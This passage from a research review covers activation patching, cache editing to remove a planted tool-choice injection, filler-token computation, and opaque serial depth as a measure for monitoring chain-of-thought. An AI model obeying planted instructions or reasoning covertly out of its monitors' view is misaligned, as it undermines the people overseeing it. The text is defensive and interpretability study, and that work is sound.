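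The type of token mattered more than the layer. Vectors from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time in Llama and 47.4% in Qwen, and vectors from names of people and things succeeded 36.1% and 39.6% of the time. Vectors from numbers did worse, succeeding 13.2% and 11.5% of the time for a calculation's inputs and 19.2% and 11.9% for its result. Vectors from early tokens also succeeded more often than those from late ones, with the rate in Llama falling from 33.6% in the first quarter of the reasoning to 22.0% in the last.

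If the vectors mainly carried an answer that forms as the reasoning proceeds, we would expect roughly the reverse, with late tokens and calculated results doing best. The models' replies after a patch suggest another explanation. After patches from the first quarter, Llama wrote out full reasoning 22% of the time, despite being instructed not to, and 67% of those replies were correct. When it replied with just a number, it was correct 10.8% of the time across all positions, barely above the 8.7% without a patch.

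So many successful patches probably work by switching the model from answering to reasoning. The question is still in the prompt, and Llama can usually solve it by reasoning. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the task is to give the total. In its original reasoning, Llama wrongly calculated 145% of 200 as 29. Mehrafarin and colleagues then patched in the vector from the word "find". The model reached the correct total of 490 by writing out a new calculation, so the vector did not need to contain that number.

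The same explanation fits their search for the best place to take a vector from. When Llama had enough room to write, a single combination of relative position and layer in the first quarter was enough to solve 71% to 80% of the problems. When the reply had fewer than 25 tokens available, vectors from the last quarter did best, but only after a search over 50 or more combinations.

As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each vector with a random one of the same length. Only 20.7% still led to the right answer, so the vector's content matters. But that content could still be little more than a tendency to reason step by step. A better control would use a vector from reasoning about a different problem, which could carry that tendency but not the solution.

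Some of the results do suggest that vectors carry information about the particular solution. Among replies that were just a number, 15.3% were correct after patches from the last quarter, compared with about 9% after patches from earlier quarters. Patches also succeeded less often when the original reasoning had reached a wrong answer, with a median success rate of 8.1% for such problems in Llama. Differences in difficulty would produce the same pattern, though, because the model is more likely to fail on harder problems however it starts.

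### States that outlast a deleted passage

In a long conversation, a passage may turn out to be false or malicious after the model has read it. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to remove such a passage from the cache with little computation. The simplest edit deletes the passage's keys and values, shifts the later ones to close the gap, and corrects the rotation of the shifted keys. Recomputing everything after the passage is exact but slow.

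They tested the simple edit on 100 tasks in which Qwen3-8B had to choose the next software tool. Each context included a planted file with an instruction to choose a particular wrong tool. After the edit, the model still failed on 72 tasks, and in 53 of those it chose the tool specified in the deleted file. The model could no longer attend to the file, but the states at later positions had been computed while the file was still visible.

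Another of their tests produced lower scores but is weaker evidence of this kind of leak. The context contained two sentences that gave different "magic numbers" for the same key, and the experimenters deleted the earlier one. With Llama-3.1-8B, the simple edit scored between 0% and 3%, compared with 100% for full recomputation. But when Qwen3-8B made an error after this edit, it usually gave the right number along with others that matched neither sentence. The edit seems to have damaged the model's reading of the text more than it leaked the deleted number.

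Li and colleagues' method leaves the later states unchanged. A small trained add-on reads the passage and what came before it, then writes new keys and values into the deleted positions to counteract the passage's influence. This reduced failures on the tool task from 72 to 14. A model can therefore behave almost as if it had never read a passage, even though the later states still reflect it.

Deleting text changes both the content that later states can draw on and those states' positions in the text. Zhou and colleagues separated these effects in their experiment on replaced records. One example first names Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, as the creator of the character Abe Sapien. A later record replaces Mignola with Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. With the old creator record hidden, the visible text still mentions Dark Horse Comics but doesn't connect it to Abe Sapien.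 The model's answer to a question about the creator's original employer therefore depends on what later states retain.

When the experimenters moved the existing states to close the gap, accuracy on such questions changed by at most about one point across three models. Recomputing the states at their original positions lowered accuracy by 20 to 41 points. The loss therefore came from the content of the states.

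Recomputation also improved answers about the current situation, from 86.3% to 93.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 84.2% to 95.7% in Qwen3-32B. The models could evidently use the recomputed states, so unfamiliarity with them probably doesn't explain the loss on the older facts. This doesn't rule out unfamiliarity for *MEMENTO*, whose model was specially trained on summaries with the other kind of state.

Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, kept every visible word and position fixed and changed only an earlier message that the model could no longer access when it answered. In their basic test, this first message sets register S to online or offline, and a later message says only that register M mirrors S. After the model has processed both, the software withholds the first message's cached states and asks about M. They then repeated the test with the opposite value in the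 first message. In one set of these pairs, changing the first message changed Qwen3-8B's answer 99 times, and the answer matched the withheld value every time. In a second set of 256 pairs, the answer changed in 131, so in about half the pairs changing the first message did not change the answer.

The wording of the later message strongly affected whether the model used the missing value. In a version about alert flags, Qwen3-8B was right 94% of the time when the flag "was made consistent with" an earlier check result, but 52% of the time, close to chance, when it "was written from" the result. A probe recovered the value from the later message's states with at least 99% accuracy under all 16 wordings that Cai and Cai tried, so the information was there even when the model did not act on it.

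Larger amounts of information were also harder for the model to use. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was well above chance with two possible values, fell towards chance with four or eight, and was zero for three-digit numbers. The model may likewise have been unable to use much of what the passcode probe recovered.

Later states can also contain a decision the model has worked out from a passage. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models an order's status and a rule that orders can be cancelled only while pending. When Li changed the status to "shipped" by replacing only that field's keys and values, Llama-3.1-8B still decided as if the order were pending. Recomputing everything after the field produced the correct decision.

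The later states could have contained either a copy of the status or the decision itself. To tell which, Li kept the status the same and changed one token in the rule to reverse the correct decision. Transplanting the later states' cache from this run reversed the model's decision almost completely, while patching the changed token alone did nothing. Eight later positions were enough to produce 74% to 79% of the effect, compared with at most 3.5% for eight positions chosen at random. Li found that the decision was stored mostly at punctuation marks and line breaks. The field's own states mattered more in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, where replacing only those states produced 55% of the full change.

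In these tests, the model had to decide immediately. When Qwen3-8B wrote a chain of thought first, replacing only the field's own keys and values made the decision follow the new status in every case. The same edit failed every time without the chain of thought. Li's explanation is that the model reads the field again while writing its reasoning and works out a new decision from it.

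## Can a model compute over tokens that say nothing?

Li found that Llama-3.1-8B stored its decision about an order mostly at punctuation marks and line breaks, which have no bearing on the order, but the rest of the text was still meaningful. A stricter test replaces the reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. The filler is the same for every question, so a reader can't learn anything about the problem from it.

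Each dot adds a position where the layers can compute results about the question that the answer position can then use. The dots allow more parallel computation, but they don't add serial depth (the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the result of the previous one).

### Early tests with dots

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with dots. They tried many lengths of filler, up to the length of the longest chain of thought. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions and fell slightly on some. Most of the sets left little room for a gain, since real reasoning raised accuracy by more than five points only on algebra word problems. There it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, while the dots gave no improvement.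 Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, also found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

These models might have lacked the skill, or transformers might be unable to use filler at all. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, ruled out the second possibility with a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the model has to answer whether any three of them add up to zero when it adds each digit separately and keeps only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is "True", because of the last three:

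$$10 + 73 + 27 \;\to\; (1+7+2,\; 0+3+7) = (10,\,10) \equiv (0,\,0) \pmod{10}$$

A written solution can list the sums of all pairs, here 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90, and check whether a third string completes any of them. The last sum is 90, and 10 completes it. A model can do the same computation over dots without writing out the sums. In one layer, each dot attends to two of the strings and adds them. In the next, it checks for a third string that brings the total to zero. The answer position then checks whether any dot has a match. All the dots can work at once because no pair's sum depends on another's.

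Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer (four layers, 34 million parameters) from scratch. On lists of 12 strings, it reached 100% accuracy with dots. A version trained without dots reached 66%, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. They also froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose as they allowed more dots, reaching 98% with about 60% of the original number, so the vectors at the dots contained results of useful computation.

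The model learned this only when half of the training examples contained dots and the other half contained the written sums of pairs, which showed the model a method it could carry out over dots. When all the examples contained dots, accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 strings, no better than without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, such as checking the second digits of a triple only if the first digits had summed to zero. In eight of nine training runs, the model did not learn to use dots from these solutions. Much human reasoning also proceeds step by step, so the result gave reason to doubt that models would learn to use filler from ordinary text.

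Goyal and colleagues built filler into training as a special pause token. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), they found gains on a range of benchmarks when the model saw pause tokens throughout its initial training, but mixed results when it saw them only in later fine-tuning.

### Frontier models

Larger models benefited without such training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer mathematics problems immediately with only a number, and placed a line of numbers counting up from 1 between the problem and the answer. Counting to 300 raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on 907 fairly easy competition problems. On generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised its accuracy from 47% to 59%. Repeating the problem several times worked about as well as counting.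 Claude Opus 3 was the earliest model to show a measurable gain from filler or repeats. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B showed no significant gain from either.

In a second study, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) used questions that chain several facts. One three-hop question asks for the official flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. The model has to get from Pushkin to 37, from 37 to Nebraska and from Nebraska to the goldenrod. Filler that counted to 300 raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions and from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

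Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt supplied the start of the reply and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that some of Gemini's answers relied on reasoning that the service did not return. Greenblatt raises no such doubt about Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 17% to 31%, about as much as Gemini's, but its three-hop accuracy rose only from 5% to 7%.

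### Four tasks with known intermediate values

Accuracy alone can't show what happens at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues therefore used two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion). Neither had been through reinforcement learning for chains of thought. Each task has at least one intermediate value that the experimenters know and can look for inside the model. The prompt includes five worked examples that also contain filler.

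| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2·bec − 21; what is 2·cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

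The first three tasks require facts from memory. In the fourth, every value comes from numbers in the prompt, and the variable names are nonsense. Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version. DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on this task but did not improve significantly on Greenblatt's nested arithmetic, so a model's response to filler on one task is a poor predictor of its response on another.

The three-point gain on the two-fact task is the net result of larger changes in both directions. Counting filler turned 135 of 1,500 answers from wrong to right, so many others must have become wrong.

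Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet all gave similar gains. Scrambled numbers or letters did about ten points worse on the one-fact task, and very long filler began to reduce accuracy. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as expected, since the model's computation at those positions can't use the question.

Brauer and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5, which did have reinforcement learning for reasoning, with its written reasoning suppressed. It gained nine points on two-fact addition and 15 on equations. When they let it write the filler itself, it followed the required format in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

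### Where the sum appears

Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 attends directly to the question. The question's share of its attention peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40, while most of the rest goes to the instructions and the worked examples. When dots separate the question from the answer, the question's share in that layer falls to 3–4%, and the dots receive 13% if there are ten of them and 18% if there are a hundred. The dots in turn give 5–12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later dots attend to earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from question to filler to answer. The percentages alone are weak evidence, because a hundred extra positions would draw some attention even if they held nothing useful.

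The logit lens gives a better view. Brauer and colleagues applied it at every layer and filler position and noted which number ranked highest. In one of their examples, the two facts are 77 and 35, the atomic numbers of iridium and bromine, and the model reaches the sum of 112 only with filler. The following figures come from the 244 two-fact questions, out of 1,000, that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots:

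- The first number (77 in the example) is clearest at the label "Filler:", just before the dots. In layer 50, it ranks highest there in 78.7% of the questions.
- The second number (35) is clearest at one of the dots, in layer 51, at 57.8%.
- The sum (112) is clearest at the answer position, in layer 59, at 88.5%.

When the model answered incorrectly, it had usually retrieved the two atomic numbers but failed to add them. After pooling over all layers and positions, both atomic numbers ranked among the top two numbers in 55% of the wrong cases and 34% of the correct ones. The sum was in the top two in 2% of the wrong cases and 22% of the correct ones. A reader could not have identified this failure from the output, which contained only dots and a wrong answer.

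Brauer and colleagues used the same method to compare filler with written reasoning. They ran DeepSeek V3 on 500 systems of equations with no filler, with 25 dots and with a full written solution. In the example from the table, the values are 50, 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. With no filler, they all appear at the answer position, the early ones in lower layers and the answer near the top. With dots, they appear in the same order of layers but are spread over many positions. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it. So in these models the dots seem to give a single pass through the layers more positions to use, rather than replacing written steps. The comparison covers one task and relies on averaged pictures, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim that the underlying algorithms differ.

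### Transplants between rows of dots

Brauer and colleagues used cache transplants to test whether the answer depends on the states cached at the dots. They paired one-fact questions that had the same given number but different facts, such as two people's ages at death. Each run had 100 dots. They replaced the cached states at the dots in one run (the target) with those from the other (the donor).

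The donor's answer moved from rank 96 to rank 11 in the target's list of likely next tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of the 500 pairs, and in 22% of the pairs where the donor had originally been right and the target wrong. The states at the dots affect the answer but rarely determine it. One likely reason is that the target's own question stays in the cache, where the answer position can read it directly. Without filler, the answer position has to read the question directly, and DeepSeek V3 still gets 54% of these questions right.

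On equations, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The transplant changed the target's answer in 35% of 409 pairs, but produced the donor's answer in only 6%. Most of the changes therefore damaged the computation without replacing its result with the donor's.

A more detailed transplant on two-fact addition tested whether the positions the logit lens picked out are the ones that matter. The donor and target questions shared one element and differed in the other. With 50 dots, the filler took up 53 positions, counting the label and similar tokens. The lens had found the first atomic number at 12 of these positions and the second at 16, with some overlap.

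| What differs | Positions transplanted | Places the donor's answer rose | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| | The 12 where the lens finds it | 65 | 4.4% |
| | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second number | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| | The 16 where the lens finds it | 49 | 1.1% |
| | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

This is strong evidence that the lens readings reflect something the model uses. If a transplant only disturbed the run, transplanting at 41 positions should have had more effect than transplanting at 12.

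### Decoding the values without knowing them

These readings required knowing which number to look for, but Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that doesn't. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers and subtracts each token's average score across all questions, which removes tokens that appear everywhere. It then adds up the remaining scores for each token and keeps the 50 tokens with the highest totals. Another language model, the judge, uses only this list to guess which values the first model was working with.

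One such list appears to come from a question about boron and neptunium. It has the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", 93 and 5 near the top, and "Californ" a little lower. "Californ" is presumably the start of californium, whose atomic number, 98, is the sum of 93 and 5.

On questions the model had answered correctly, the intermediate value was among the top two decoded tokens 35% to 85% of the time, depending on the task and model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, named the value in its first two guesses 82% to 94% of the time. When Brauer and colleagues gave the judge a list from a different question, its success rate fell to about 1%, so the lists contain information specific to each question.

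However, the judge contributes some knowledge of its own. On two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3, it found both numbers in 82.3% of cases when given the full list and in 36.4% when given only the numbers in it. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two correct numbers with random ones but kept the words, the judge still found both correct numbers in 39.2% of cases. It presumably inferred them from the names of the elements. Those names also appear in the question, so their presence in the list doesn't show that the model had looked anything up. The equations are a cleaner test because a judge can't infer values from their variable names. The middle variable's value was among the top two numbers in 82.1% of cases, and using the judge raised this by half a percentage point.

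The procedure suits values that correspond to a single word or number. Brauer and colleagues expect it to be harder to use for something like an intention, and they didn't test a model that had learned to conceal its intermediate values.

### Filler that changes how the model answers

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), published in the same month, tested many more types of filler and found less uniform results. It used 17 types, from Fibonacci numbers to lists of animals, and compared 13 models with counting filler. Claude Opus 4.5 gained about ten points on four-digit multiplication and eleven on arithmetic, and nearly every type of filler helped it. DeepSeek V3.2 gained seven points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic. GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either.

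Qwen3-235B benefited from all 17 types when it counted the variables in a piece of code, but from none on arithmetic. On multiplication, the types that did the most harm when the prompt had no worked examples helped the most when it had five or ten.

The most extreme case was Qwen3.5-397B. With ten worked examples, it solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler and about 92% with Fibonacci numbers or dots as filler. With lists of animals, fruits or colours, it solved almost none and wrote very long outputs instead of short answers. The words had evidently changed the kind of reply it wrote, much as some of the vectors that Mehrafarin and colleagues patched into Llama switched that model from answering to reasoning.

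Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler has to attend to the question to help. They gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems with no worked examples and, in one condition, blocked the filler's attention to everything before it, so the filler tokens could attend only to each other. Accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with ordinary counting filler and 60.7% with blocked filler. The small gain remained even though the blocked filler could hold no information about the two numbers to multiply. The researchers suggest that extra tokens may help by changing where attention goes or by shifting the answer to a later position.

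Other measurements on Qwen3-235B are harder to interpret. On the task of counting variables, animal names helped more as filler than Fibonacci numbers did. A probe on the averaged filler vectors picked out the correct answer 70% of the time with animals and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. Baherwani and colleagues recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy by patching vectors from an animal run into a Fibonacci run in the first 30 or so layers. This included 95% at layer 0, where the probe did no better than chance. A vector at that layer holds little besides the identity of its token, so patching it is much like swapping one filler word for another. The patching therefore confirms that the choice of words matters, but it doesn't show what the model computes at those positions.

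Filler can also help with a second task. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so in 33.5% of the odd cases without filler and 44.5% with filler. It did no worse on the other multiplications with filler. This condition is easy to check from the last digits of the two factors. Filler did not help significantly with two harder conditions that involved remainders after division by 3 and 7.

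Their attempts to teach the skill failed. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences among types of filler and made it better at multiplication, but afterwards it scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, a difference within the noise. Fine-tuning on filler sequences written by Opus 4.5 did not help either. The sequences contain none of the computation Opus did at those positions, so Qwen had only the counting or the dots to imitate.

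### What a change of mode can explain

Qwen3.5-397B collapsed because of a change in how it answers. The gain from blocked filler must also have a cause unrelated to the particular question, perhaps a change of mode, a shift in attention or the later position of the answer. Such effects could also account for part of the gains in Greenblatt's tests, because a rise in accuracy looks the same whatever its cause.

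These explanations fit some other results badly. In Opus 4.5, filler after a multiplication problem added 8.9 points, while filler before it added only 1.6. If filler were only a signal to answer more carefully, it should work as well before the question as after it. Removing the sentence that told the model about the filler made no difference, so the gain does not come from following an instruction to use it.

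The transplants are the strongest evidence against a general effect of filler. Donor and target had the same instructions, worked examples and dots, so any such effect was already present in both runs. Replacing the target's states at the dots with the donor's still moved the answer towards the donor's, and almost all of this effect came from the positions where the lens had found the relevant number. The decoded values also differed from question to question. In DeepSeek V3, then, the states at the dots held results specific to each question, and later computation used them.

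These results may not have produced the whole rise from 31% to 61% on the equations. A transplant shows that the answer depends on the states at the dots, but some of the gain could still come from a general effect of longer prompts. The blocking experiment could separate the two, but Baherwani and colleagues ran it on a different model and on a task where filler added only a few points. If someone blocked the dots from reading the question in DeepSeek V3, any remaining gain on the equations would have to come from a general effect.

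## How much can a model work out before it has to write something down?

The dots gave DeepSeek V3 more positions to work in, but each position still had the same number of layers. That number limits how many sequential steps a model can take without writing a token, however long the text is. This limit follows from the attention equations.

### Why a longer text does not make the computation deeper

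In an ordinary transformer, layer $l$ reads only vectors from layer $l-1$, at its own position and earlier ones. Write $d(t,l)$ for the number of layers in the longest chain of computation that ends at the vector $x_t^{l}$. An embedding has no layers behind it, and each layer adds one step to the longest chain it reads from:

$$d(t,0)=0, \qquad d(t,l)=1+\max_{j\le t} d(j,l-1)=l$$

The result does not depend on the position $t$. In Qwen3-8B, the final vector at the last word of a novel is computed through 36 layers, the same number as the final vector at the first word. Attention can bring a result from any earlier position, but always moves it up one layer. The number of routes that janus counted grows enormously with the length of the text, but no route passes through more than 36 layers.

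The blogger nostalgebraist describes the resulting trade-off in *information flow in transformers*. A result from a higher layer has more computation behind it, but later positions have fewer layers left to work on it.

All the tokens in a prompt are available from the start, so the software can run layer 1 at every position at once, then layer 2, and so on. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so it processes the whole prompt in 36 rounds. A calculation that needs 37 rounds, each depending on the one before, cannot fit.

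A model samples each token from the output of its top layer and feeds that token into the bottom layer on the next pass, so a computation can continue through all the layers again. When Qwen3-8B reads a prompt of 10,000 tokens, it runs 36 layers at each position, or 360,000 layer computations in total, but the longest chain in which each computation depends on the one before has only 36. When it writes 10,000 tokens itself, it does the same number of layer computations, but the longest chain can include all 360,000.

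### A chain of lookups

Suppose a prompt describes six lockers. Locker 1 holds the key to locker 5, locker 5 the key to 3, locker 3 the key to 8, locker 8 the key to 2, locker 2 the key to 7, and locker 7 the key to 4. Someone starts at locker 1 and uses each key to open the next locker until they have opened all six. Which locker does the last key open?

Take a toy model with three layers, each of which can do one lookup. If the model has to answer at once, it runs out of layers halfway. If it can write an intermediate result, a second pass finishes the job:

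| | Answering at once | After writing "8" |
|---|---|---|
| Input at the bottom | 1 | 8 |
| Layer 1 finds | 5 | 2 |
| Layer 2 finds | 3 | 7 |
| Layer 3 finds | 8 | 4 |

Dots in place of the "8" would not help this method. The model might find 8 in layer 3 at the first dot, but layer 1 at the second dot can read only embeddings, so the model would have to start again from locker 1.

Dots do allow a better method, in which the model works on all the lockers at once. Each locker gets its own dot. In layer 1, every dot looks up the key in its own locker. In layer 2, the dot for locker 1 reads the result from the dot for locker 5, which gives locker 3, two steps ahead. In layer 3, it reads the two-step result for locker 3, which gives locker 2, four steps ahead. (A dot can't read later dots, so the model needs a fresh row of dots for each layer.) Each further layer doubles the reach, so a ten-layer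 model could follow 512 steps instead of ten. The three-layer model still can't follow six steps, and for any fixed number of layers, some chains are too long even for this method.

Trained models fall far short of these figures. In Greenblatt's tests, every model scored at or near chance on questions that chained four facts, even though large models have dozens of layers. Recalling a single fact can take many layers, and a model must also have learned to use its layers in the right order.

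### More positions mean more parallel work

The number of layers does not limit how much work a model can do in parallel. This matters for the 3SUM puzzle in Pfau and colleagues' experiments, which asks whether any three strings in a list add up to zero. A list of 200 strings has about 1.3 million triples but only 19,900 pairs. Attention compares positions in pairs, so Pfau and colleagues expect a model without filler to fail once the list is long enough. Filler adds positions across which the model can divide the work.

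Complexity theory uses idealized circuits to describe the difference between parallel and serial work. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when the number of levels stays fixed and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$. Each gate takes any number of yes-or-no inputs and outputs whether all, any or most of them are "yes".

Earlier work had shown that such a circuit can imitate a transformer that answers immediately. Pfau and colleagues point out that this is still true when the transformer writes filler first. Suppose the circuit needs $m^3$ gates for an input of $m$ tokens. If $n^2$ filler dots follow a question of $n$ tokens, the input has roughly $n^2$ tokens and the circuit needs roughly $n^6$ gates. The gate count is much larger but still a fixed power of $n$, and the number of levels is the same.

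In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved the converse, that transformers with enough filler can solve every problem in TC0. Their construction uses one filler token for each combination of items that must be checked. For 3SUM on $n$ strings, that would be one token for each choice of three strings, or $n^3$ tokens. The model checks each combination at its own token, and each layer evaluates one level of the logical formula that defines the problem.

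Some problems probably lie outside TC0, such as working out where objects end up after a long series of shuffles, deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, and evaluating a long nested expression of "and", "or" and "not". Most complexity theorists expect this, but no one has proved it. If these problems do lie outside TC0, filler cannot let a transformer solve them. A long enough chain of thought can, as earlier papers by Merrill and Sabharwal and by others established, because each written token adds another pass through the layers and so increases the depth of the computation.

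Repeating layers also adds depth. Merrill and Sabharwal studied looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. If the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of the input length and the model has enough filler, it can decide whether two points in a network are connected. The locker method needs the same growth in depth, because each doubling of the chain's length takes one more layer. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes filler as enlarging the workspace and recurrence as adding sequential depth.

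### What the theorems assume

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses a simplified transformer. Its attention heads read only the highest-scoring position, or the average of several if they tie, whereas real heads spread their attention over all positions. The number of digits in its arithmetic grows slowly with the length of the text.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, checked which of these choices affect the result. Ordinary softmax attention gives the same class, provided the model can sharpen its attention as the text grows. Wider vectors make no difference once each position has enough bits to distinguish it from the others. But numerical precision matters. If the model stores each number in a fixed number of bits, it can solve only the problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates and can't decide whether most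 of a long row of bits are ones. Real models use fixed precision, usually 16 bits or fewer. But 20 bits are enough to number the positions in a text of a million tokens, so it isn't obvious which idealization is closer to practice.

All these results concern inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, so they don't predict whether Qwen3-8B will solve a particular 500-token problem. They also show only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find those weights, and in Pfau and colleagues' experiments with dots, it often didn't.

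### Measuring the depth of a particular model

To measure how much a real model can work out before it writes something down, we need to count something more exact than layers, because designs differ in what they call a layer and in how much happens inside one. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed such a measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They are interested in monitoring, because if long serial work has to pass through the written reasoning, a reader has a chance of noticing what the model is doing.

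Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations between two points that a person can read. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, as does applying a function such as a square root to one number. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. In general, a sum of $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up.

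Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is practically impossible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the operations the model performs. Their smallest example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps (multiply, then apply the activation function), the second takes four because adding four numbers takes two more steps, and the output takes three, for a total of nine.

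They did the same by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, treating every token as readable. The smallest has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the nearest 512 tokens, and each of these adds 169 steps. The other four cover the whole text of $T$ tokens, and each adds $151 + 2\log_2 T$. Reading in the token and producing the output take 48 more:

$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times (151 + 2\log_2 T) + 48 = 4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$$

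At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the result is 4,490. Doubling the length of the text would add only eight steps.

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

These steps are tiny. One layer accounts for about 170 of them, so 4,490 steps may amount to only a few steps of reasoning.

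Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes the bound from a model's code. Its results are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its feedforward blocks for each token, and found a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that this design probably lowers depth, but their example had only 28 layers, against Gemma's 48, and they measured it on a much shorter text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) later reported a greater depth for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 than for the ordinary version, using figures from the same program. The mixture-of-experts version has 26 billion parameters and a depth of 21,235, while the ordinary version has 31 billion and a depth of 13,750.

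The measure depends on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a set of points alone, or whether training tied those points to human language. They expect current chains of thought to pass, but think much heavier reinforcement learning could change this.

### A revised rule for what counts as readable

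Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, tried to settle that question with a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published an earlier version of the proposal on its blog in September 2026. Under their rule, an output counts as a readable point if it meets three conditions:

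- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
- The model can produce only tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, apart from a few markers with a defined function.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, for example as a code for its internal states.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not break these conditions, even if the chain of thought becomes garbled. Sheffield and colleagues chose the conditions this way because no one can know before training how legible the reasoning will be. If the figure is low, the model can do only a limited amount of work between tokens, but people may still be unable to understand the tokens.

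They also count steps differently. One step can be any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one. Two 16-bit numbers fit into one such value, and a multiplication can share a step with the addition that follows it. With these savings, the depth of Gemma 3 1B comes to 1,954 instead of 4,490, although the model is the same. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they give an approximation:

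$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

For Qwen3-8B and a text of 32,768 tokens, this gives 36 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 2,880.

No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 by their count. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token, so a model with sixteen times as many active parameters is about twice as deep. Companies do not publish these figures for closed models, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the computation in its frontier models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4.

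The definition fits some architectures poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a normalization many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 steps. Each of these operations handles only 16 numbers and has no trained parameters, so it can't do any reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their measure.

Kimi-K3 is harder to analyze because the argument that each step requires another layer does not apply to some of its layers. Like the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5, these layers keep a running state and update it from one position to the next without moving to a higher layer. The updates are simple enough for a circuit to combine many of them in parallel, so they increase depth only moderately. Sheffield and colleagues still find this increase somewhat concerning, though less so than the same increase from additional layers.

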